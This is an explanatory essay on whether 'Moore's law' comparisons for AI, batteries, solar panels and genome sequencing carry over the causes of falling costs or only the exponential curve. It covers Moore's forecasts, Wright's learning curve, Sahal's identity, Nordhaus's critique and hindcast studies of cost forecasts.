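# "Moore's Law for X": Whether Comparisons with AI, Battery and Genome-Sequencing Costs Carry Over the Causes or Only the Curve

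## What Moore's law says and what a comparison with it can carry over

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. People now also speak of a "Moore's law for" other technologies whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year, such as solar panels, batteries, genome sequencing and, lately, artificial intelligence.

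In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standardized test, falls 13-fold a year. By their figures, that is four times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing, six times as fast as for computing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. This ranking alone is not enough to predict what AI will cost in 2030. Suppose batteries got cheaper because factories made more of them, and chips got cheaper because many firms worked to the same timetable. Each trend would then last only as long as its own cause, and neither cause would necessarily apply to AI.

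### Moore's two predictions

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point defects spoil so many chips that the cost of each working component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. His graph had only five data points, by the Computer History Museum's count.

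The same article also forecasts cost, though people quote that forecast much less. Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. That means cost was to halve every eighteen months while the component count was to double every twelve, so the two rates differed from the start.

Ten years later, the count had followed the predicted trend. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors: about 20 from larger chips, about 32 from finer lines, and about 100 from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He thought cleverness had nearly run out and could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines together had given a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that growth would slow to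 about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The pace slowed at once, earlier than Moore had forecast in 1975. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he had counted on a new kind of memory chip to sustain annual doubling for a few more years, but it turned out to lose data to stray radiation. Still, his 1975 forecast differed from his 1965 one in a way that matters for every later "Moore's law". In 1965 he extended a trend, whereas in 1975 he analysed its causes, found that one of them was running out, and correctly predicted a slowdown, though not its date.

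### Three quantities under one name

The best-known version of Moore's law concerns the number of transistors per chip, which Intel's *Press Kit* describes as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Many people quote eighteen months instead, but Moore told an interviewer in 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, that he had never said that. The figure came from David House, an Intel colleague who was estimating chip performance.

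Cost per transistor is a different quantity. According to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), it fell over fifty years from $30 in current dollars to about a billionth of a dollar, an average halving about every seventeen months. But the decline had slowed by the decade before 2015. By Mack's figures, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year in that decade, while the cost of making each square centimetre of silicon rose by about 10% a year. The cost per transistor was therefore falling by only 17 or 18% a year (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825), which means it halved about every three and a half years.

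Computing per dollar, the quantity that matters most to AI developers, also depends on how fast the transistors switch, how much power they use, how well engineers arrange them, and what the seller charges. Smaller transistors used to be faster and use less power as well, so all these measures improved together, but that link broke in the early 2000s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how governments could check one another's AI projects, cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware now gives about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, which means it doubles in a little over two and a half years. The paper treats algorithmic progress, the reduction in the computation needed for a given AI result, separately and puts it at about threefold a year. Algorithmic progress also affects the price of AI at a fixed level of performance,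 but no version of Moore's law covers it.

Looser uses of the term "Moore's law" keep less of its original meaning. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi complained in 2002 that interpretations had spread to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. Moore himself seemed relaxed about this. By 2006, he wrote, people had attached his name to "nearly any exponential change in technology".

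### Exponential trends and how to read them

An exponential trend is a quantity that changes by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the generalized Moore's law, the rule that a technology's cost falls exponentially with calendar time, as

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where p₀ is the cost at the start, t is time, e is the constant 2.718… and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling.

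Percentage declines over different periods are easy to misread because they multiply rather than add. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI score falls by about 47% per quarter. A buyer therefore pays 0.53 of the original price after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 0.08, after four. That is roughly a 13-fold drop in a year, and the price halves in a little over three months.

On an ordinary chart, a price that falls exponentially drops steeply and then looks almost flat. A logarithmic chart gives equal ratios equal height, so the step from $1,000 to $100 is as tall as the step from $100 to $10. An exponential trend appears as a straight line whose slope shows the rate of change. If Roodman and Bye's multiples are ratios of these slopes, as they appear to be, the price of sequencing fell by about 47% a year, as much as AI's price falls in a quarter, and the price of batteries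 fell by about 13% a year.

The plot makes huge extrapolations look modest, a drawback Moore noticed in his own 1965 graph. Readers could hardly see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand.

### Wright's learning curve

A second rule leaves the calendar out. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the labour and cost of building an airplane against its number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points fell along a straight line. In its usual modern form the rule is

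C(n) = C₁ · n^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, n is the total number of units ever made, often called experience, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage every time. That percentage is the learning rate. For solar panels it is about 20% per doubling of the number installed, according to Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in the total, would then leave about a tenth of the original cost.

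The cost in the formula is defined in two ways. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, associates Wright with the average cost of all units so far, while others use the cost of the latest unit. The choice changes the level of the curve but makes almost no difference to the learning rate over a long run.

The name "learning curve" is more of a problem, because it implies an explanation. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, quotes Wright's reasons for the fall in cost: workers became more proficient, fewer changes interrupted them, machine setup time was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let the factory use less skilled labour. Some of this is learning by doing, meaning savings from the practice of production itself, but some looks like economies of scale, meaning savings from producing more at once. Thompson (2012), in *The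 Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts only one of Wright's explanations as unambiguously learning, and adds that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Later users made bolder claims, including the Boston Consulting Group, which in the 1960s sold its clients the "experience curve" as a fall of 20 to 30% in all costs per doubling, without limit.

### Price and cost

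Both rules describe cost, which is what a producer spends to make something. Most of the available data are prices, which are what buyers pay. Farmer and Lafond, like many others, use one word for both, but margins, subsidies, taxes and shortages can make price and cost diverge for years.

Memory chips are an extreme case. In the 1997 interview with Scientific American, Moore said their prices had dropped 80% in a year, although makers were not producing five times as many chips. A company that has already built an expensive plant and hired its engineers loses less by selling chips below their total cost than by shutting down, as long as each chip sells for more than the extra expense of making it. A glut of this kind looks like a technical advance on a price chart. High margins have the opposite effect. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, and Epoch AI notes that because Nvidia's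 margin is relatively high, buyers get less computing per dollar from its chips than from some rival chips.

The gap also appears in Wright's own industry. Between September 1941 and August 1944, Boeing cut the direct labour in each B-17 bomber airframe by 89%, from 142,837 hours to 15,316. Yet Mishina reports that the price the US government paid fell by only 40% between the first B-17E and the last B-17G. The first figure counts only labour, while the price also covered materials, which made up much of an airplane's cost, and the improvements Boeing kept making to the bomber. Roodman and Bye's numbers for AI are prices, and a reader, Nils H. Lehr, objected in a comment on their article that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

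### The shape, the learning curve and the coordination

At a minimum, a "Moore's law for X" can carry over the shape of the curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic plot against time. Checking for this shape requires only a price series, but the shape is so common that it is weak evidence of anything deeper. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that technical performance usually improves exponentially, by 3 to 65% a year depending on the technology. These rates correspond to doubling times from more than twenty years to less than a year and a half. Not every technology improves, however. Farmer and Lafond show that coal costs about the same as in 1890, adjusted for inflation, and that nuclear electricity in the United States costs two or three times as much as when it began.

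Some comparisons with AI claim only that the curves have a similar shape. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the doubling times of several AI measures with that of Moore's law, then extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time to systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as the 2023 model GPT-4 by 2030. The calculation does not depend on why chips improved. The paper adds that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

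Carrying over a learning curve is a stronger claim, because it treats production as the cause of falling costs. If the claim is right, cost should fall faster when production speeds up and more slowly when it slows down. This can't be tested while production grows at a steady rate, because the doublings then come at regular intervals and cost also falls exponentially with time. Suppose the learning rate is 20%, meaning that cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, and the total doubles every two years. Cost then falls by about 11% a year. If orders drop and the next doubling takes four years, the decline slows to about 5% a year if production drives the savings, but stays at 11% if the trend depends only on time. Because falling costs also raise sales, the informative cases are those in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a war. Lafond, Greenwald and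 Farmer note that people have often read the relationship as causal and based policy on it. If that reading is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), an engineer who plans the training of a language model uses Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft", tokens being the fragments of text on which a model trains. But Wright's curve related the cost of an airplane to the number already built, while the engineer's relates the quality of one model to the amount of text it has processed. The formula is the same, but the engineer's curve does not include Wright's claim that making more of a product makes it cheaper.

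Coordination, the most demanding of the three, means that many firms invest toward a shared, dated target because each expects the others to meet it. It has four signs. First, a published target with dates lets companies with no contract between them plan for the same year. Second, suppliers invest before demand exists. A maker of chip-printing machines, for example, has to start on a new model long before any customer can use it. Third, rivals pool research that none of them could pay for alone. Fourth, a firm that falls behind is penalized. Moore explained that this penalty was severe in chips because finished silicon sold for about a billion dollars an acre whatever was on it, so a company that fitted fewer transistors onto each acre had to charge more for each one.

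The penalty for falling behind proves little by itself, since competitors punish laggards in any fast-moving business. Dated targets that firms actually follow, such as the chip industry's roadmaps, are much rarer. They also make the pace change when expectations change, which neither the passage of time nor the volume of production would do. Moore recalled that once chip makers recognized that a new manufacturing generation came every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of each other. That is one well-placed insider's recollection, and other things were changing in the industry at the time.

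*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) attributes the practical force of Moore's law to coordination, in an industry whose technology made repeated doublings plausible for a long time. It finds that some AI trends match or exceed the pace of Moore's law, but that the field has no single accepted cadence. AI developers certainly compete with one another, so they may well face the penalty for falling behind, but on this account they lack a shared target with dates.

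## Why different causes produce the same exponential curve

In 1979 the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out that Moore's law and Wright's law are equivalent whenever production grows exponentially, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*. This equivalence is why a straight line on a logarithmic chart is poor evidence of what makes a cost fall.

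### Sahal's identity

Take Wright's formula, C(n) = C₁ · n^(−b), and write it in logarithms:

log C = log C₁ + ω · log n

Here ω is just −b, the change in log cost for each unit of log experience. Now suppose that experience grows at a constant rate r, so that n = n₀ · e^(rt) and log n = log n₀ + rt. Substituting gives

log C = (log C₁ + ω · log n₀) + ωr · t

The part in brackets does not change over time. The rest is a straight line whose slope is

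μ = ωr

and that is the generalized Moore's law. A forecaster who thinks cost depends on production and one who thinks it depends on the calendar will therefore draw the same line through the same points, and neither line will fit better.

With a learning rate of 20%, ω is log 0.8 divided by log 2, or −0.322. If experience grows by 40% a year, r is log 1.4, or 0.336. Their product, μ, is −0.108, so cost falls by about 10% a year. If growth in experience then drops to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by only about 3% a year, while the time trend still predicts 10%. Ten years after the slowdown, a product that cost $100 when it began would cost $74 under Wright's law and $34 under the time trend.

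The difference takes years to show, because experience is measured as total production to date. If annual production has long grown by 40% a year and suddenly grows by only 10%, the total still rises by 31% in the first year and by 19% in the fifth. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in cost would ease from 10% to 8% in the first year and to 5% by the fifth, which is easy to miss in noisy prices. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for this smoothing when production fluctuates at random around a steady trend. For a product whose output grows by about 10% a year, the formula implies that the growth of experience fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth of production. An industry can therefore go through booms and slumps while its costs still seem to fall simply with time.

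The identity holds well in real data. In 41 years of solar panel figures, Lafond and colleagues estimated r at 0.318 and ω at −0.380. Their product is −0.121, which matches the result of fitting price directly against time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, made the same comparison for 62 technologies and found close agreement, although some of the series were only roughly exponential.

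Sahal's identity also shows that a fitted learning rate can be a poor measure of how fast producers learn. Lafond and colleagues estimate that milk production improved by about 2% a year and wind turbines by just under 4%, but their estimates imply a learning rate of 83% for milk and 5% for turbines. The learning rate measures improvement per doubling of cumulative output, which takes about a century for milk but took only two years for turbines. The milk series tracks a measure of performance instead of cost, and the researchers had to estimate how much milk farmers had produced before the data began.

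Nagy and colleagues also consider Goddard's rule, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, so cost depends on how much an industry makes each year and not on its past production. When annual production grows at a constant rate, cumulative production grows at that rate too, so economies of scale and accumulated experience would produce the same cost curve.

### Research spending and successive technologies

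In Sahal's algebra, n can be any measure of effort, not just production, as long as it grows exponentially and cost falls by a fixed percentage each time that measure doubles. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) confirmed this in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* for patents across 28 fields of technology, and for revenue in integrated circuits. They also found that the fitted exponents depend on which measure of effort the analyst picks.

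So research spending can produce the curve without production experience, but only if it keeps growing. A laboratory with a flat budget adds the same amount to its total effort every year, so the total grows by a shrinking percentage and costs fall more slowly. Chips are the best-known case of research that did keep growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In their account, the trend stayed steady because growth in the number of researchers offset the fall in each one's output. This result partly reflects their method, which divides the pace of progress by the number of researchers and so credits research with whatever production experience contributed. But if they are right, the number of researchers has to keep rising to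 maintain the same pace.

A succession of technologies can also produce an exponential, even if each of them levels off. A single technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears some limit. The usual formula is the logistic function

T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

where T is performance, K is the limit, τ is the date at which performance reaches half the limit, and r now stands for the speed of the rise. Add up several of these curves, each with a later date and a higher limit, and the total climbs in steps. From far enough away the steps look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. *The real cost of sequencing* (2016), a paper on genome data, describes Moore's law in this way.

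Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for such steps in the densest chip that Fairchild, and later Intel, offered each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves. Density rose at least tenfold within about six years in each wave, then barely moved for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years is one doubling every 33 months, the same doubling time they got by fitting a plain exponential to the years after 1973. The six-wave curve fitted better than the exponential, even on a measure that penalizes extra parameters.

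I would not rely heavily on the number six, because the search procedure favoured plateaus and the curve has eighteen adjustable parameters for at most 55 yearly observations.

Companies also release chips in generations, which would produce steps even if the underlying technology improved smoothly. More broadly, S-curves add up to a straight line on a log scale only if each new wave multiplies performance by about the same factor and arrives at about the same interval. The logistic formula doesn't explain why the waves would arrive so regularly. Rising research budgets might explain it, and so might an industry that plans its investments around a shared date.

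### Trial and error in a connected design

Sahal's identity assumes Wright's law. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) tried to explain why cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component alters the costs of d components, including the one changed. For instance, if a conveyor belt replaces the forklift that moves boxes across a room, the cost of loading and unloading them may also change.

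Improvement then proceeds by blind trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

The simplest case has one component, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, an attempt has probability c of lowering it, and a successful attempt halves it on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, from half of attempts at a cost of 0.5 to one in ten at 0.1, so halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total.

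Connections make success rarer, because several components have to draw good costs at once. After many attempts, m, the cost follows

c ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd is 1, cost falls by 50% with each doubling of attempts. If γd is 3, it falls by about 20%, the figure that studies of learning curves often report. The total number of components makes no difference to this slope. That said, nobody has a good independent measure of γ, so the model can accommodate a 20% learning rate but does not predict it.

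The formula has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of production. McNerney and colleagues say the attempts could come from learning by doing, research or capital investment. If each unit produced brings one attempt, the result is an ordinary learning curve, but if laboratories make the attempts, cost depends on research instead. For cost to fall exponentially with time, the number of attempts has to grow exponentially, whatever their source.

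Real designs are less even, with some components tied to many others and some to few. Engineers can improve a component by changing anything that affects it, so its rate of improvement depends on the easiest such change. The component whose easiest change is hardest eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. In simulations with one such bottleneck, costs stall for long periods and then drop suddenly, but with several equally bad ones the drops average out and the decline looks smooth. Slow parts also come to limit progress when parts get cheaper at different rates as production grows. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of cells that make hydrogen from water, in which one fast-improving part shrinks from 51% of the cost to 24% after a thousandfold increase in production. The slower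 parts then make up most of the cost, and the learning rate of the whole cell declines.

The model predicts that technologies with more tightly connected parts improve more slowly. The natural test would use engineers' charts of which component affects which, but Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, could find only one such chart for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew. They turned to patents and counted six words, including "prevent", that inventors tend to use when describing how one part interferes with another. Across 27 fields, the rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count. This moderately supports the prediction, but the measure is crude and about two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained.

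One reason the pace of improvement in chips might not transfer to other technologies may be that chips process information at very low power. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that this lets designers keep components from disturbing one another. In machines that handle a lot of power, the parts have to match each other to work efficiently, and the power creates side effects that designers must deal with.

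### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus attacked the learning curve from another side. Because falling costs also raise sales, production responds to cost as well as the other way round. In *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2011), Nordhaus set this out with two equations. The first gives the rate at which the price falls:

p = b · g + h

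Here g is the growth rate of output, b is the true learning exponent, and h is progress from every other source. Nordhaus calls h "exogenous", but it includes research, economies of scale and ideas from other industries as well as fundamental inventions. The second equation gives the growth of output:

g = ε · p + z

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and z is growth in demand that has nothing to do with price. An analyst who plots cost against experience sees only the ratio of p to g. Solving the two equations gives that ratio as

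β = (b · z + h) / (z + ε · h)

Nordhaus's example assumes a demand elasticity of 1, demand that grows by 4% a year on its own, and outside progress of 1% a year. If the industry learns nothing from production, the true coefficient b is zero, but the estimated coefficient β is 0.2, so an analyst would report a learning rate of 13%. If b is 0.25, the true learning rate is 16%, but β is 0.4 and the analyst would report 24%.

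When h is zero, β equals b, even if demand responds to price. When h is positive, the fitted exponent β is too high as long as ε times b is less than 1. In the extreme case where demand grows only because prices fall, z is zero and the formula reduces to β = 1/ε, so the supposed learning curve reflects only the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 3 would yield the familiar 20% learning rate, regardless of how much anyone had learned.

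Nordhaus then tried to separate learning from time in American data. For the whole non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007, a fit on experience alone gave a learning exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean a learning rate of 77%. Across 34 industry groups, the estimates with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated (0.009). These sectors are much broader than the single products for which Wright drew his curve, though Nordhaus defends using them by arguing that their output and prices are unusually well measured. The results are good evidence that smooth data cannot separate the two causes, but much weaker evidence that learning by doing is small.

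The error matters most for policy. Some energy and climate models select technologies partly by their learning rates, and assume that each new wind farm or solar plant makes later ones cheaper. If the rates are too high, the models favour technologies whose future savings will not appear, or would have appeared anyway.

Defenders of learning curves reasonably reply that a forecast does not need the right cause. Ouassou and colleagues consider an industry in which research and production both drive costs down. Fitting a curve to production alone attributes the savings from research to production, but the forecast will still be good as long as the two keep growing together. Suppose cost falls by 20% each time both double, but would fall by only 10% if production alone doubled. A forecaster who assumes 20% will be right while both keep doubling together, but a government that doubles production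 with subsidies and leaves research where it was will get half the saving it expected. Lafond and colleagues, who use such curves for forecasting themselves, accept this limit and regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not the causal link.

Both kinds of progress probably operate at once. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, follows Nordhaus in combining them in one formula, in which cost falls with both experience and time. In the earlier example, growth in experience drops from 40% to 10% a year. If half of the original decline in cost came from outside, cost would keep falling by nearly 7% a year, compared with 3% under Wright's law alone and 10% under the time trend alone.

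### Data that could separate the causes

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied the Second World War, when military orders rather than falling costs drove production. Erratic growth is useful in peacetime too, because under a formula from Lafond and colleagues, the more the growth of experience has varied, the more precisely an analyst can estimate the effect of experience on costs.

Slumps in production could separate the effect of practice on cost from the effect of scale. When annual production falls, the running total still rises, so Wright's law predicts that cost will keep falling slowly, while Goddard's rule predicts that it will rise. Nagy and colleagues had few such cases, because production of the technologies in their database rarely fell by much.

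The effects of research effort and of time can be separated in fields where effort did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues report that Magee's group, using yearly patents to measure effort, found such fields in which costs still fell exponentially. That counts against a simple relationship between effort and cost, though patents are an imperfect measure of effort and a field can borrow ideas developed in others. Comparing research budgets directly with production would be better, but Ouassou and colleagues note that the budget figures are often missing, so analysts use production alone.

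Another approach is to trace individual improvements instead of studying the curves, as *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (2025) proposes for solar power. Once researchers know which change made a panel cheaper, they can ask what jobs the people behind it held, and sometimes which company they worked for. A price series doesn't show whether a saving began in a laboratory or on a production line, but the two leave different records.

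## Forecast tests across many technologies

Researchers can test how well a cost trend predicts later costs without knowing why the cost falls. In a hindcast, they forecast the later years of an old price series using only the earlier years, then compare the forecasts with the actual prices. A close fit to the whole series is much weaker evidence, because the analyst has already used the years that a forecast would have to predict.

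### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, spanning 10 to 39 years. They included every series they could find that had both figures for at least ten consecutive years and a unit that kept roughly the same meaning. For each series and each possible starting year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later years. Three formulas each used one quantity, either time (Moore's law), cumulative production (Wright's law) or annual production (Goddard's rule). The fourth was Wright's law with a one-year lag. The fifth combined cumulative and annual production, and the sixth, which Nordhaus had used, combined cumulative production and time.

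Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. According to the fitted error curves, a forecast typically missed by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The choice of formula made little difference, and errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Aluminium, sugar and beer were among the easiest to forecast.

The model that combined production and time fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. This is a practical consequence of the problem Nordhaus raised, that smooth data do not show how much of the decline in cost was caused by production and how much by time.

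Goddard's rule did significantly worse than the others over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that producers cut costs by learning from experience as well as through scale. That inference is shaky because annual production fluctuates more than cumulative production, so it would track a smooth fall in cost less closely even if neither caused it.

### How large the errors are

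Farmer and Lafond left production out and asked how far wrong a simple time trend is likely to be. Their rule takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the past five years and extends it from the latest price. Nagy and colleagues had instead drawn a line through all the earlier points, so whenever the latest price was off the line, their forecast began with a jump back to it. Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift, which means that a lucky or unlucky year shifts the price for good and the trend carries on from there. Under that assumption, the variance of the forecast error is

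variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes and less when the record is longer.

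Suppose K is 0.1, the forecaster has five past changes, and the horizon is ten years. The bracket is then 10 + 100/5, or 30, and the variance is 0.01 × 30, or 0.3. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.55. Since these are natural logarithms, an error of one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7, in either direction. If a $100 product has been getting 10% cheaper each year, the forecast for ten years ahead is $35, with a range of about $20 to $60. The true price should land in that range about two times in three. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the short record. With twenty past changes instead of five, the factor would drop to about 1.5.

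K varies greatly between technologies. The table applies the formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates, using each full series as the past record.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Past yearly changes | Error factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | 7% | 0.06 | 22 | 1.3 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 37 | 2.4 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 36 | 3.9 |
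| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 12 | 35 |

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve unevenly. Across the sample, the rate of improvement accounted for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations. Whatever the cause, fast trends are much harder to forecast precisely than slow ones. For DNA sequencing, the formula gives a near-certain fall in price over ten years, but the one-standard-deviation range runs from a 130-fold drop to a drop of about 150,000-fold.

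To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, even after allowing for having to estimate K from five observations. A likely reason is that unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance in the worked example raises the factor from 1.7 to about 2.2.

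Farmer and Lafond then added a correction for such runs and chose its strength to make the errors match, so the match in overall size is not an independent test. Averages from the individual series pointed to a much weaker correction. The better evidence is that the same strength worked at nearly every forecast horizon from one year to twenty.

The trends were also fairly stable. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond increased the past data they used from four yearly changes to sixteen, which would not happen if old data soon became irrelevant. They found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this. Some series changed course sharply, but not often enough to make the forecasts poor on average.

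Moore's law has passed a short forecast test on computer chips, its original subject. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every actual count fell within their predicted range.

### Why production figures add so little

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of hindcast for Wright's law on 51 products. They took Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies and dropped DNA sequencing, which lacked production data, and electric ranges, whose output had not grown. Each forecast used five past yearly changes in cost and experience, along with actual production in the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

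Even with that help, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the time trend, and mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods' errors were usually similar in direction and size.

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because experience is a running total of production, which smooths out booms and slumps. For black-and-white televisions, the yearly growth of production had a standard deviation of 0.37 in logarithms, against 0.09 for the growth of experience. For isopropyl alcohol, the figures were 0.07 and 0.002. When experience grows that steadily, it closely tracks time, and by Sahal's identity the two laws then give the same forecast.

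Lafond and colleagues' error formula for Wright's law makes this exact:

variance = σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · r_f² / (s² + r_p²))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly cost changes that experience does not explain. The average growth rate of experience is r_p in the past and r_f over the forecast period, and s measures how much past growth varied from year to year. If growth never varies, s is zero, r_f equals r_p, and the fraction is 1, so the formula becomes the one for the time trend. Irregular growth makes the fraction smaller because the analyst can see how cost responds to faster and slower production. Solar panels had more irregular growth than most products, but their fraction is still about 0.85 if average growth continues unchanged. The fraction also reduces only one of the formula's two terms.

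We should therefore expect a near tie from these data whether or not production lowers costs. Nagy and colleagues conclude the same about their own database, which has too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth. The hindcasts are good evidence that cost trends tend to persist, and they give a usable estimate of the forecast error, but they cannot show why the trends persist.

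### Alberth and Magee

Two other studies each found one forecasting method clearly better, but they disagreed on which. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) tested experience curves on twelve technologies, including solar panels, memory chips, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. It forecast costs one to six doublings of cumulative production ahead, rather than for particular dates. One doubling usually took two to six years.

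Alberth's forecast errors were centred on zero on a logarithmic scale, but in dollars the forecasts were too low on average. For example, if the forecast is $100 and the true price is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the average price is $125. Budgets based on the central line of a logarithmic chart will therefore tend to be too small.

The journal version of Alberth's study, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (2008), added a comparison with time and reported that forecasts from experience were "vastly superior" to forecasts from time. Lafond and colleagues note that their own method and data were different. The choice of technologies may explain part of the difference in results. Alberth's twelve include nuclear plants, Brazilian ethanol and combined-cycle gas turbines, all of which Farmer and Lafond excluded because their data showed no statistically clear decline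 in cost over time. Without a clear decline, a time trend provides little basis for a forecast. A few technologies could also decide the result in a sample of only twelve, so the near tie in the larger samples deserves more weight.

Alberth's case studies show that a tolerable error in forecasting a technology's price can lead to a very large error in forecasting its "learning investment", the total extra that buyers must pay before the technology becomes as cheap as its established rival. For Brazilian ethanol, the forecast of that total came within a factor of ten only after buyers had paid about 70% of it.

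*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, by Magee's group, found that time predicted performance better than effort, as measured by patents. An exponential trend over time accounted for more than 70% of the variation in log performance in all 28 fields of technology studied, while patents accounted for less than 50% in nine of them. Performance grew exponentially even in the fields where patenting did not.

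Patents do not measure production, though, and the results show how well curves fit past data, which is an easier test than forecasting. A working-paper version of *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* offers a compromise, using the time trend for long periods that span several designs and the experience curve for a single design made in a single factory. The 
second case would fit Wright's original subject, the building of one type of airplane.

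### Solar forecasts and later prices

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied these methods to energy planning. They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. They used a form of Wright's law that gives a range of possible costs for a given amount of production, then used those ranges to estimate a range of costs for the whole energy system in three scenarios. In their estimates, a rapid move to clean energy cost trillions of dollars less than staying with fossil fuels, even without counting damage from climate change.

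This result depends on the causal reading of Wright's law, which the hindcasts cannot confirm. If costs fell only with time, a country could wait and buy the same panels later at a lower price, and the case for building quickly would be weaker.

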